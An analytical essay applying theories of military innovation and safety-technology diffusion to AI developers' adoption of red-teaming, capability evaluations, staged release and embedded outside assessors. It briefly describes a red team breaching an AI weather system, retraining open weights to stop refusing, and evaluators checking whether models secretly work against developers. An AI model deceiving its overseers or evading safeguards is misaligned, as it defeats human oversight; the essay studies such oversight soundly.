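A latecomer gains by copying only if it can build up the necessary industry fairly easily and the inventor's know-how spreads. Both conditions held before the First World War. In 1905 most of Japan's warships were British-made. Japan bought foreign ships, studied them closely and improved on the designs, and by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and larger than their British counterparts. Germany made rapid progress in matching the *Dreadnought* in the same period.

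Weapons have since become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software code, while the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with the others, and engineers learn to prevent this largely through years of work on earlier models. Much of their knowledge is tacit and spread across thousands of people, so hiring away or kidnapping one key engineer would not transfer it.

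China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter is the main modern case. China benefited from foreign investment, trade and large-scale cyber espionage to a greater degree than Germany had. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (2019), Mauro Gilli told the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady that China had worked on the relevant type of jet engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on engines in the previous decade. Its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, he said. Stolen designs leave out many production details, and mistakes as small as rinsing a new weld with the wrong water can ruin a part.

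Mauro Gilli argued that some production techniques take a very long time to master, however much a country wants them. He was answering political scientists, who often objected to the Gillis' work on the grounds that a state that wants a weapon badly enough will find a way to get it. His point also matters for adoption-capacity theory, because an air force may have enough money and be willing to reorganize, yet still lack a plane worth reorganizing around.

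The argument is weaker where a state can buy a weapon it cannot build. Robert Farley points out in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the Gillis pay little attention to the arms trade. He adds that governments restrict exports because technical difficulty alone does not stop the technology from spreading.

It also applies much less to simple weapons. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how SpektreWorks, an American company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed attack drone. The company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and its copy was flying in combat less than a year later.

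### When change makes a force worse

*Dangerous Changes* (Kuo 2022) argues that innovation can make a force less effective, and that this is most likely when the force's commitments have outgrown its resources. Scholars have mostly studied innovations that worked, which is partly why it is easy to treat adoption as success and refusal as failure. Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the U.S. military and reported that he had found none.

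His main case is tank warfare before the Second World War. Since the 1980s, historians have been revising the popular story that Germany invented a revolutionary way of using tanks while conservative British generals held theirs back. Most of the German army still moved on foot, by rail or with horses. It gave radios and engines to a select group of assault divisions and otherwise built on tactics from the end of the First World War, in which tanks, infantry and artillery worked together. The British were more radical. They set up an Experimental Mechanized Force (Tuck 2023) and later deployed brigades made up almost entirely of tanks, which they expected to fight with very little support. These brigades performed poorly against German and Italian forces in North Africa in 1941 and 1942.

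Kuo traces the mistake to growing duties combined with a shrinking supply of money and soldiers. A service under both pressures cannot do its job with its existing methods, so its officers are drawn to anything that seems to offer much more for much less. They interpret limited test results generously and rush development. They also fund the new method by cutting the old ones, which leaves nothing to fall back on if it falls short. Kuo expects a force facing only one of the two pressures to change more gradually and test more along the way.

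This makes opponents of change useful. Kuo calls them "maintainers" and argues that their resistance forces enthusiasts to produce evidence. Inskip was also trying to save money when he chose fighters over bombers, but by then Tizard's committee had spent years testing radar and learning how to get its warnings to pilots.

The North African campaign had many causes besides British doctrine, so it cannot settle the matter alone. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, adds American cases, including preparations for strategic bombing before the Korean War. Kuo argues only that the double squeeze makes a bad choice more likely, not that a force under milder pressure will usually choose well. Still, researchers can observe budgets, commitments and the quality of testing before a war begins, so they can judge whether a refusal was reasonable without knowing who won.

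### Drones in the U.S. Army

In his August 2026 study, Jake Steckler, a researcher at GovAI and former Army aviation officer, lists eight kinds of barrier to AI adoption in the U.S. military: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight. His main example is autonomous drones, including a program in which he served.

In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired Apache attack helicopters with drones. Its commander told Steckler that up to 95% of missions succeeded with the pairing, compared with 80% when the aircraft worked alone. In 2014 the Army began to put Apaches and a drone called the Shadow under one command. It chose the Shadow largely because it was familiar, and it treated the drone as an extra pair of eyes for helicopter pilots. But the Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could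 handle, and some units deployed without theirs. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron the top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army kept the program going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

Careers help explain this, as Rosen would expect, but lack of money does not. The Army rewarded officers who persisted and reported success, and those who saw the problems had no good way to raise them. Its drone operators are enlisted soldiers who are paid less than the pilots they work with, and people who go through its AI scholar program have fared worse in promotions than the Army at large. A narrow idea of the task also contributed. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation center dismissed calls for more drones because they would "start taking away from manned platforms".

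The episode was both a failure to change and a change that the Army should have abandoned. Officers who left their Shadow drones behind would look like slow adopters in a count of units using drones, but they had found that the Shadow did not help.

A serious threat can force armed forces to change, as it has in Ukraine. Senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted cheap drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and later ones controlled through fiber-optic cable, because both seemed low-tech and lacked prestige. The needs of troops at the front eventually overcame that resistance. Ukraine also cut its approval time for unmanned systems, which had been one to two years, to as little as two weeks. Steckler expects that a total war with a power like China would remove most American barriers to change too, starting with politics and bureaucracy.

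Some obstacles would remain, because the United States depends on China for drone batteries and rare earth minerals, and building up other supplies would take years. This is close to the Gillis' argument, although here the United States lacks factories and materials as much as know-how.

Steckler also wants to keep some of the barriers. During the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. In Vietnam, it introduced the M-16 hastily, leaving marines with a rifle prone to fail. He therefore argues for modernizing testing and oversight instead of removing them, and criticizes the Pentagon for cutting the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% in 2025. His evidence comes from interviews and his own service, so it shows more about how each barrier works than about which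 one matters most.

### What to look for in other organizations

None of these mechanisms is unique to armed forces. For each one, the table lists what a researcher could look for in any organization and what evidence would count against it.

| Explanation | What to look for | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside pressure (Posen) | A threat or public failure, followed by orders or money from those who oversee the organization | The change was well under way before outsiders stepped in |
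| Careers (Rosen) | Specialists in the new practice reaching senior posts | The practice thrives although its specialists stay junior |
| Prestige (Farrell; Goldman and Eliason) | Copying of admired peers, even where their practice fits badly | The organization copies obscure rivals whenever their methods work |
| Know-how (Gilli and Gilli) | Experienced staff, and failed attempts by newcomers with enough money | Newcomers quickly match the leaders using published instructions |
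| Harmful change (Kuo) | Growing duties, shrinking resources and old methods dropped before anyone has tested the new one | The organization tested the new method thoroughly and kept the old one as a backup |

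## Can a theory about weapons explain the spread of safety practices?

The main objection to applying Horowitz's theory to AI developers is that a new weapon benefits the force that adopts it, while much of the benefit of a safety practice goes to other people. If a company finds that its model could help someone make a biological weapon and holds the model back, the company pays for the tests and loses the sales, but most of the people who benefit are strangers. A company may therefore have all the money and organizational capital it needs to adopt a safety practice and still decide not to.

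No published study appears to apply adoption-capacity theory to AI safety practices. The case for applying it rests on reasoning and on how armed forces have handled their own safety devices.

### Private cost, shared benefit

Suppose a practice costs a developer c, including any delay, and brings it a benefit b, while everyone else gains s. A developer that looks only to its own interest adopts the practice when b > c, but the world as a whole is better off whenever b + s > c. The objection concerns practices for which

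b < c < b + s.

For example, an evaluation might cost a company $10 million and prevent expected losses of $4 million to the company and $50 million to other people. Running it would leave the company $6 million worse off, even though everyone together would be $44 million better off.

Horowitz's two conditions, enough money and enough organizational capital, determine only whether a company can run a safety evaluation, not whether it wants to. He could usually assume that a state wanted a better way of fighting, because a state that ignores one may lose a war. For safety practices, capacity may be necessary but not sufficient. The theory would then be refuted by a poor, rigid developer that carried out a demanding practice, but not by a rich, flexible one that did nothing about safety.

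The private benefit also differs by practice. Red-teaming finds faults that would embarrass a company or drive away customers, and monitoring helps protect its own computers. A company gains much less from promising to stop developing a model. The safety frameworks published by the end of 2025 fit this pattern, since all of them protect models in use but some set no conditions for halting development. Halting may also be the hardest step to carry out, because someone must have the authority to overrule the people who build and sell the product. The pattern could therefore reflect a lack of capacity as well as a lack of motive.

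### Companies, small numbers and unfinished practices

Horowitz wrote about states and militant groups, but he took the idea of organizational capital from research on business, which makes it easier to apply to AI companies. However, a company can hire its rivals' staff far more easily than a navy can recruit officers from a foreign fleet. AI developers may therefore be able to buy some of the know-how that armed forces have to build up slowly, although hired experts still need managers who will act on what they find. Horowitz's rule that extra money does not make up for missing organizational capital may be too strict for these companies.

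There are also few developers to compare, so a pattern that seems to support the theory could be due to chance. Suppose six developers have high capacity and six have low, and four of the first group and two of the second adopt a practice. If capacity made no difference and six of the twelve adopted at random, a split at least that favorable to the theory would occur about 28% of the time. Even a split of five to one or better would occur about 4% of the time.

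Treating each practice at each company as a separate case gives more data, but the same executives make many of the decisions, so the cases are not independent. Comparing practices within one company is better because it holds wealth, age and leadership constant. If the company adopts the easy practices and skips the demanding ones, a lack of capacity is a plausible reason. If it skips cheap and easy ones, it probably did not want them.

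Safety practices are harder to observe than warships, so researchers often have to rely on what companies publish. Because reporting takes staff and money, well-resourced developers could look like better adopters just because they report more, which would create a spurious correlation between capacity and adoption. Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal work, like METR's team at Anthropic, can avoid this problem, but only at companies that let them in.

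It is also hard to see when a safety practice works, because a successful safeguard usually leaves no visible result. It therefore has no demonstration point, as nuclear weapons had at Hiroshima. Accidents can partly serve that purpose. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI thinks its product safeguards would have stopped, is about as close as monitoring has come to a public demonstration.

Developers are still inventing many AI safety practices, so nobody can say exactly what adopting them requires. Carrier warfare was once similarly unsettled, and navies that had carriers disagreed for years about how to use them. A researcher can estimate what one version of a practice requires at one date, before looking at who adopted it.

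None of these replies resolves the objection about motive. One way to judge how much it matters is to look at a case where armed forces had to adopt something that made their own weapons harder to use.

### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) classes PALs as security technologies, which prevent unauthorized use, rather than safety technologies, which prevent accidents. One safety technology is a sensor that can tell a weapon's normal flight from a fall off a loading truck.

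In an early PAL design, engineers placed a decoder deep inside the weapon and ran a cable from it to a socket near the surface. The decoder controlled a switch in the arming circuits. Until the decoder received the right code, the circuits stayed disconnected and the weapon could not arm.

A thief can defeat a lock by guessing the code or by going around the lock. Designers made guessing harder with longer codes, which grew from three or four digits to twelve, and with a limit on wrong tries. If a lock allows t tries at a code of d digits, the chance of guessing it is

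t / 10^d.

Five guesses at a four-digit code have a 1 in 2,000 chance of including the right one, compared with 1 in 200 billion for a twelve-digit code. To stop people from bypassing the lock, designers built it into the weapon so that tampering would make the weapon unusable.

This improvement made PALs harder to share. An engineer could describe an early PAL as a lock on a circuit and reveal little about the bomb, but thoroughly explaining a later one could reveal something about the weapon's design.

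### Thirty-five years to lock the American arsenal

Around 1960, American inspectors visited NATO airfields where allied pilots sat ready to take off in planes loaded with American nuclear bombs. At one German airfield, the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine.

In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and the five options his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him. The cheapest, at about $3 million, covered only Jupiter missiles and the bombs on allied planes kept on alert. Kennedy chose the most extensive, at about $23 million, which Wiesner considered a relatively small cost. Wiesner expected the work to be complete by August 1964. The US National Security Council's *Assignment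 of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program the top priority in the country.

The armed forces had long resisted PALs because they feared losing their independence and because a lock might fail or a code might not arrive in a war, not because of the cost. Wiesner's answer to the second worry was that, in an emergency, headquarters could give the code to the American custodian in the field, who would then be as ready to act as before. This made the lock easier to accept, but it also meant that a unit could have a PAL with no change in who could use the weapon.

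Something like that may have happened with the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on fitting it with PALs until a feasibility report was ready. The nuclear safety expert Bruce Blair later said that the Air Force, worried that codes would be unavailable in a crisis, had set them all to eight zeros and kept them there until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, which doesn't rule out that the code was set to eight zeros.

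There were delays with other weapons too. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many short-range nuclear weapons still had no PALs, and fitting them all took two more years. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks. The Navy finished installing comparable controls only in about 1997.

This is a long delay for a cheap device that a president supported. Part of the reason may be organizational, since every unit needed a secure way to receive and store codes. Wiesner thought this could be very simple or very complex, depending on who held the codes. But the order in which weapons got locks fits an explanation based on need and motive better. Kennedy's program began with weapons that foreign troops might seize or fire. It reached submarines last, where no foreigners had access and radio contact was unreliable.

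The armed forces came to accept PALs largely because the locks also let them spread weapons more widely across Europe, which made the weapons harder for an enemy to destroy or capture all at once. This raised the private benefit of adopting the locks. For the same reason, one of the worries Ding describes about sharing such devices is that a country with better protection against accidents may deploy its weapons in riskier ways.

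### Why share a lock with one rival and not another?

An accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion anywhere could start a war, so a country with good safety devices has reason to give them even to its enemies. The United States shared such technologies with Britain, France, the Soviet Union and later Russia, but it withheld important ones from China and Pakistan. Ding set out to explain the difference.

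Existing explanations focus on the risks to the country offering help. Help with safety might look like approval of nuclear weapons and encourage more countries to build them, and leaders who help a rival can expect political attacks at home. Ding accepts that these concerns matter but argues that the technology itself also affects whether sharing is feasible.

Ding's argument starts from tacit knowledge, which matters more for some devices than for others. A description of the basic idea may be enough to share a simple device, but sharing a complex one requires scientists on both sides to work together closely, and any conversation could give away a secret about the weapon. Ding argues that sustained technical cooperation builds the trust they need to pass on the know-how while keeping the secrets. Without such cooperation, a government that wants to help may be unable to do so safely.

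He tested the argument on four cases, using archives and interviews with senior people. The table lists the cases, and its last column gives a rough judgment of whether one would have expected the same result from American politics alone.

| Recipient and years | Technology | Result | Would politics alone predict it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared | No, it was the main enemy |
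| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld | Yes, because of fears of espionage |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld | Yes, it had just tested a bomb |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared | Yes, relations were good at first and its arsenal looked insecure |

The Soviet case is the strongest evidence against an explanation based only on political cost. The United States gave its main enemy information about PALs in the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis. Proliferation risk also does not explain well why the United States treated China and the Soviet Union differently, since both already had the bomb, although American officials worried that China might pass technology on to others.

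The three cases involving complex devices separate the explanations less well. Russia had close scientific ties with the United States and a government that Washington wanted to help. China and Pakistan had weaker ties and more opponents in Washington. A better test would include a complex device shared with a country that American politicians distrusted, or a simple one that China or Pakistan asked for. Without such cases, Ding's evidence fits a political explanation almost as well as it fits his own.

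Ding also explains whether the United States shared a technology, not whether the other country adopted it. When American officials approached the Soviet Union about PALs again in 1971, they reportedly found little interest. Accounts differ on how much the Soviets relied at the time on technical locks and how much on people watching one another.

Pakistani officials were also wary, fearing that an American device might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. After 2001 the United States instead spent about $100 million on helicopters, detection equipment and training to help secure Pakistan's arsenal. American officials believe that Pakistan later developed its own version of the PAL. If they are right, it did so without the close cooperation that Ding thinks is needed to transfer complex technology. However, outsiders have little way of knowing how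 well Pakistan's locks work.

### What happened between the American and Chinese laboratories

Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, took part in the cooperation with China and Russia. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Chinese scientists asked for PAL technology well before the period Ding studied. Harold Agnew, a former head of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 and brought the request back to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help.

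The refusal does not fit Ding's argument well. Many American weapons still had simple mechanical locks at the time, so the United States could presumably have explained the basic idea, as it had done with the Soviets twenty years earlier. The legal reason is not very convincing either. The treaty bans assistance only to countries that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and China had exploded its first in 1964. Agnew thought the decision was shortsighted.

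Hecker tried again in 1994. After visiting China's weapons laboratories, he proposed starting with joint scientific research, which he thought was the best way to build trust. He also proposed working on nuclear weapons safety, in which his Chinese hosts had expressed particular interest. He and his colleagues believed that China relied on careful handling to prevent accidents and that its warheads lacked some of the safety features built into American ones.

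The State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. Most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. Staff at Los Alamos complained that the program would look nothing like their work with Russia, in which American and Russian weapons scientists had dealt with each other directly. Hecker writes that the laboratory lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

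This supports Ding's account of what was missing in China's case and explains why it was missing. Washington's fears kept the scientists from forming the relationships needed to transfer complex technology. Since the political risks led to the weak technical cooperation, it makes little sense to ask which of them was the real cause.

Even the limited program ended in 1999 for political reasons. A congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen designs for advanced American warheads. China's government broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained secret information by spying, but had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also warned against giving up scientific contacts, and Hecker says the American government ignored this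 advice.

Both sides later wanted to resume cooperation. A Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons program, could get officials in Washington to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. The American government never sent the letter, and the weapons laboratories never resumed direct cooperation.

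Hecker is not a neutral witness, since he proposed the program and still thinks it was right. He rejects the common American view that China built its nuclear program mainly by theft and imitation. New Paradigms Forum gives more weight to foreign technology, arguing that China's civilian nuclear industry grew in considerable part by systematically acquiring it. But several of Hecker's details, including the refused requests and the unsent letter, do not depend on who is right about this.

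He believes the Chinese scientists cared less about specific weapons secrets than about how American laboratories trained people and did research. Scientists who had studied in the West brought home habits such as checking computer codes against experiments. The Chinese weapons academy later opened its own graduate school, partly to keep know-how from disappearing as older scientists retired. The school had 1,266 students in 2021. Both the habits and the school helped China build what Horowitz calls organizational capital.

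A highly capable organization can still put little of its capability into safety. In 2004 Hu Side, the academy's former director, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear materials and related tasks. The academy's main job was looking after the weapons themselves, so it preferred to cooperate on basic science.

China's civilian institutes were more receptive. In June 1998, American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing showing officials how to combine locks, sensors and accounting methods to protect nuclear material. Such cooperation resumed after the break. Hecker believes it greatly improved security at all of China's nuclear sites, but he is not sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because the Americans had lost direct contact with it.

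The exchanges also changed what some Chinese experts wanted. When Hecker raised the danger of nuclear terrorism in 2004, his colleagues told him it was not a problem in China. It took several visits and workshops to persuade them otherwise. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved physical protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a further program that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, drawing on these long relationships.

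In 2016 the American and Chinese governments opened a nuclear security training center outside Beijing. Experts from both countries met there in July 2026, but NTI (2026) reports that rivalry between the two countries had by then derailed official cooperation on nuclear security.

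## What does each safety practice demand of an AI developer?

A developer can start some safety practices with a few people and some spare computing time, while other practices work only if executives give up decisions they now make themselves. According to Horowitz's theory, practices that demand more money or more organizational change should spread more slowly. The ratings below apply his theory to five practices. They are not a published result, and someone else could reasonably rate some practices differently.

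A practice's financial demands include staff, computing and sales lost to delay. Its organizational demand depends on who would lose control of a decision. The demand is low if a team can carry out the practice without taking a decision away from anyone, medium if the team's work can delay a product or a training run, and high if top executives have to let someone else decide. This measure avoids the circularity of Horowitz's benchmark because it does not depend on who has already succeeded.

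A lack of money should limit testing mostly at smaller developers, since a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model can pay for most tests of it. If the largest developers still differ in how much they test, then under the theory the likely reason is a difference between their organizations.

### Red-teaming

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) divides red-teaming into four steps: guessing what could go wrong, designing attacks, carrying them out and proposing fixes.

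The cost depends largely on the number of attempts. Suppose that an attack gets past a model's safeguards once in every 1,000 tries, and that each try is independent of the others. To have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, a team needs n tries, where

1 − 0.999^n ≥ 0.95.

That takes about 3,000 attempts. At five minutes each, one person would need 250 hours, but software can make thousands of attempts overnight. Companies still need a few people to invent new kinds of attack. Red-teaming also has commercial value because customers dislike products that strangers can hijack, and specialist companies sell it as a service. This private demand makes red-teaming easier for everyone to get, as it did with railroads in Horowitz's account.

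Getting the organization to act on the results is harder. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, including two while still developing the questions. Of the other 15, six worked at technology companies, five did research at universities, two worked for independent red-teaming companies and two worked on government projects. Their products included shopping, social media and therapy apps. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year of experience.

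Most of the red teams had ten members or fewer, and the "blue teams" that defended the systems were usually larger. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that market leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu could spare staff and computing for security, while companies trying to catch up cared mainly about avoiding mistakes and keeping their users.

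The division of tasks also affected what the teams found. In several organizations, the same people attacked a system and then suggested fixes, or worked closely with the engineers who had trained it. One interviewee thought this made red-teamers less creative, because they looked for flaws where they knew the training might have left some. Other red-teamers worked from lists of banned words, one of which had four to five thousand terms from government agencies and internet-monitoring firms. They could check whether a chatbot repeated a listed word, but had little reason to look for dangers not on the list.

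Launch schedules caused the most open conflict. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, any serious finding meant expensive changes. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted that the red team should let the blue team win. In a test of weather prediction software, the red team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI system. Managers at first wanted to use the team's fake disaster reports as publicity, but later ordered the team to stop its attacks. The e-commerce engineer said her company would "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety.

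The researchers recruited partly through interviewees' own contacts and heard only one side of each dispute, so the study cannot show how common such conflicts are. Most of the products were also far from the research frontier. The technology has changed since then, too. Eleven interviewees wanted help from automated tools but found the available ones too inaccurate or unsuited to their work, whereas OpenAI used automated attackers on Astra in 2026.

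In the weather case, a small team had enough money and skill to find a severe flaw but lacked the authority to make anybody fix it. A practice's demand for money and skill is therefore separate from its organizational demand. Both are low for red-teaming that only produces advice, but the organizational demand rises to medium if the findings can delay a launch.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

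An evaluation team starts with a harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and works out which steps a model would have to perform to cause it. The team turns those steps into tasks and tries to get the model's best performance, for example by switching off its safeguards and giving it tools. The team then compares the results with a threshold and reports them to someone who has to act on them.

The tasks require specialists, since a general software engineer cannot judge whether a laboratory protocol would work. Getting a model's best performance takes further effort. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, has pointed out that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one with the help of the software around it, known as a harness. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports her view that testing a complete agent remains expensive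 and that the methods are still developing. A developer that spends too little on the harness may get a low score and wrongly conclude that its model is safe.

Evaluations cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose a set of evaluations costs $5 million. That adds 1% to the cost of a model that took $500 million to train, but 50% to the cost of one that took $10 million. The smaller developer may need fewer tests if its model is clearly weaker than others already on the market. Otherwise, evaluations burden it more than red-teaming does.

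Testing several versions of a model during training takes more computing than testing only the final one, and research managers have to accept interruptions to a run that may be going well. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo studies whether models deceive or work against their developers and sells that expertise, so it has an interest in more testing. But its point about timing is hard to dispute, since at least one of the models involved had not been released.

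Outside evaluators such as SecureBio, which works with Anthropic, can supply some of the expertise, but managers still have to be willing to change the schedule when a result is bad. Both kinds of demand seem medium, though the financial demand seems higher for small companies working near the frontier.

### Staged deployment, and what open weights do to it

A staged release might start with the developer's own staff, then add selected testers, a limited group of customers and finally the public. At each stage, the developer looks for misuse and unexpected behavior and decides whether to expand access. It also has to check who its early users are and monitor their accounts.

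The largest cost is usually the revenue lost to delay. Suppose a model would bring in $10 million a week for the 26 weeks it stays competitive. Holding it back from nearly all customers for four weeks would forgo up to $40 million of a possible $260 million, or about 15%. The loss is smaller if customers buy the company's older model in the meantime, or if the company holds back only a few dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking skills. The organizational demand is medium because sales teams lose control of the launch date.

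All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Users then send requests over the internet and never hold a copy of the model, so the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, add safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the model's weights loses most of these powers, because anyone can download the weights, run the model in private and train it to stop refusing requests. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability, the developer can take down its own copy but can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

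Limiting who gets a model's weights does not help much unless every recipient keeps them secret. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them online.

A developer can still stage the release of an open-weight model in some ways. In 2019, OpenAI published the weights of its GPT-2 language model in four sizes from February to November, starting with the smallest. A developer can also offer a model through its own service for a few months before publishing the weights. Both approaches give the developer time to learn before the final release, but the developer cannot undo that release. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, and it should include versions deliberately retrained to cause harm.

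Open weights make it easier for outsiders to reproduce tests. Solaiman noted that this may require access to a model's weights, and outsiders don't need permission to access the weights of an open model. They still cannot see how the company trained the model or what its staff worried about.

A company that depends on open releases to attract users would have to give up that strategy to fully stage its deployments. That is a high organizational demand, so staged deployment should spread more readily among developers that already sell access to models they run on their own computers.

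### Outside assessors with inside access

Embedded assessors work inside a developer's offices and study material that the public cannot see. The developer first agrees on a scope with the assessors, vets them, and gives them equipment. The assessors then test models and read internal records, and they show the developer a draft so that it can ask them to remove secrets before publication.

Hosting a team of outside evaluators costs little by the standards of frontier AI. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is two person-years of work, or about $1 million at $500,000 per person per year. The research nonprofit Transluce takes no payment for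 its six weeks at OpenAI, which provides computing, devices and workspace.

*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a much larger figure. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. The money is for building capacity in a new field that includes red-teaming and safeguard testing, so it doesn't measure the cost of admitting a few assessors. But it shows that the practice could become expensive if every large developer needs a permanent team. The arrangement also raises a problem of independence, because Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

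Independent review demands a lot of an organization because executives lose some control over what the public learns about their company. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) describes how hard this was to negotiate. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Yet both companies sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures discussed included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

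To judge a model's risk, outsiders need some of the information that companies most want to protect, and this conflict remains no matter who does the assessment. For example, a new training method may be both a commercial advantage and a reason to expect dangerous abilities soon.

Anthropic has given up some of its power over external reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, although the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments. Under the arrangement announced on October 15, Anthropic has no veto. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

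These categories may be broad in practice. In the first assessment under the new access arrangement, METR reported that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside a bank, but those examiners represent a regulator, and a bank cannot simply end their visit.

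OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within that run.
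- Transluce will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish what it learns as the work goes on.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That work could still make a model safer, but an assessor whose main audience is the developer does less to inform everyone else.

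OpenAI keeps several kinds of control over publication. It may ask for redactions of confidential information, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows it to request delays. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

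Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes tighter limits on the assessor. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant more access. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about such models, so the public report will leave out the kind of system involved in the Hugging Face break-in. An unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. Transluce can report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

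OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticizes the narrow scopes and says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

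OpenAI has made the practice of embedding assessors easier to adopt by narrowing it. Its researchers can keep working much as before, since they do not have to assume that an outsider may read any given message. Anthropic's version is more demanding, although the company controls redactions and so keeps the final say over evidence. Researchers who count both companies as having embedded assessors should record what the assessors can see and what they can publish.

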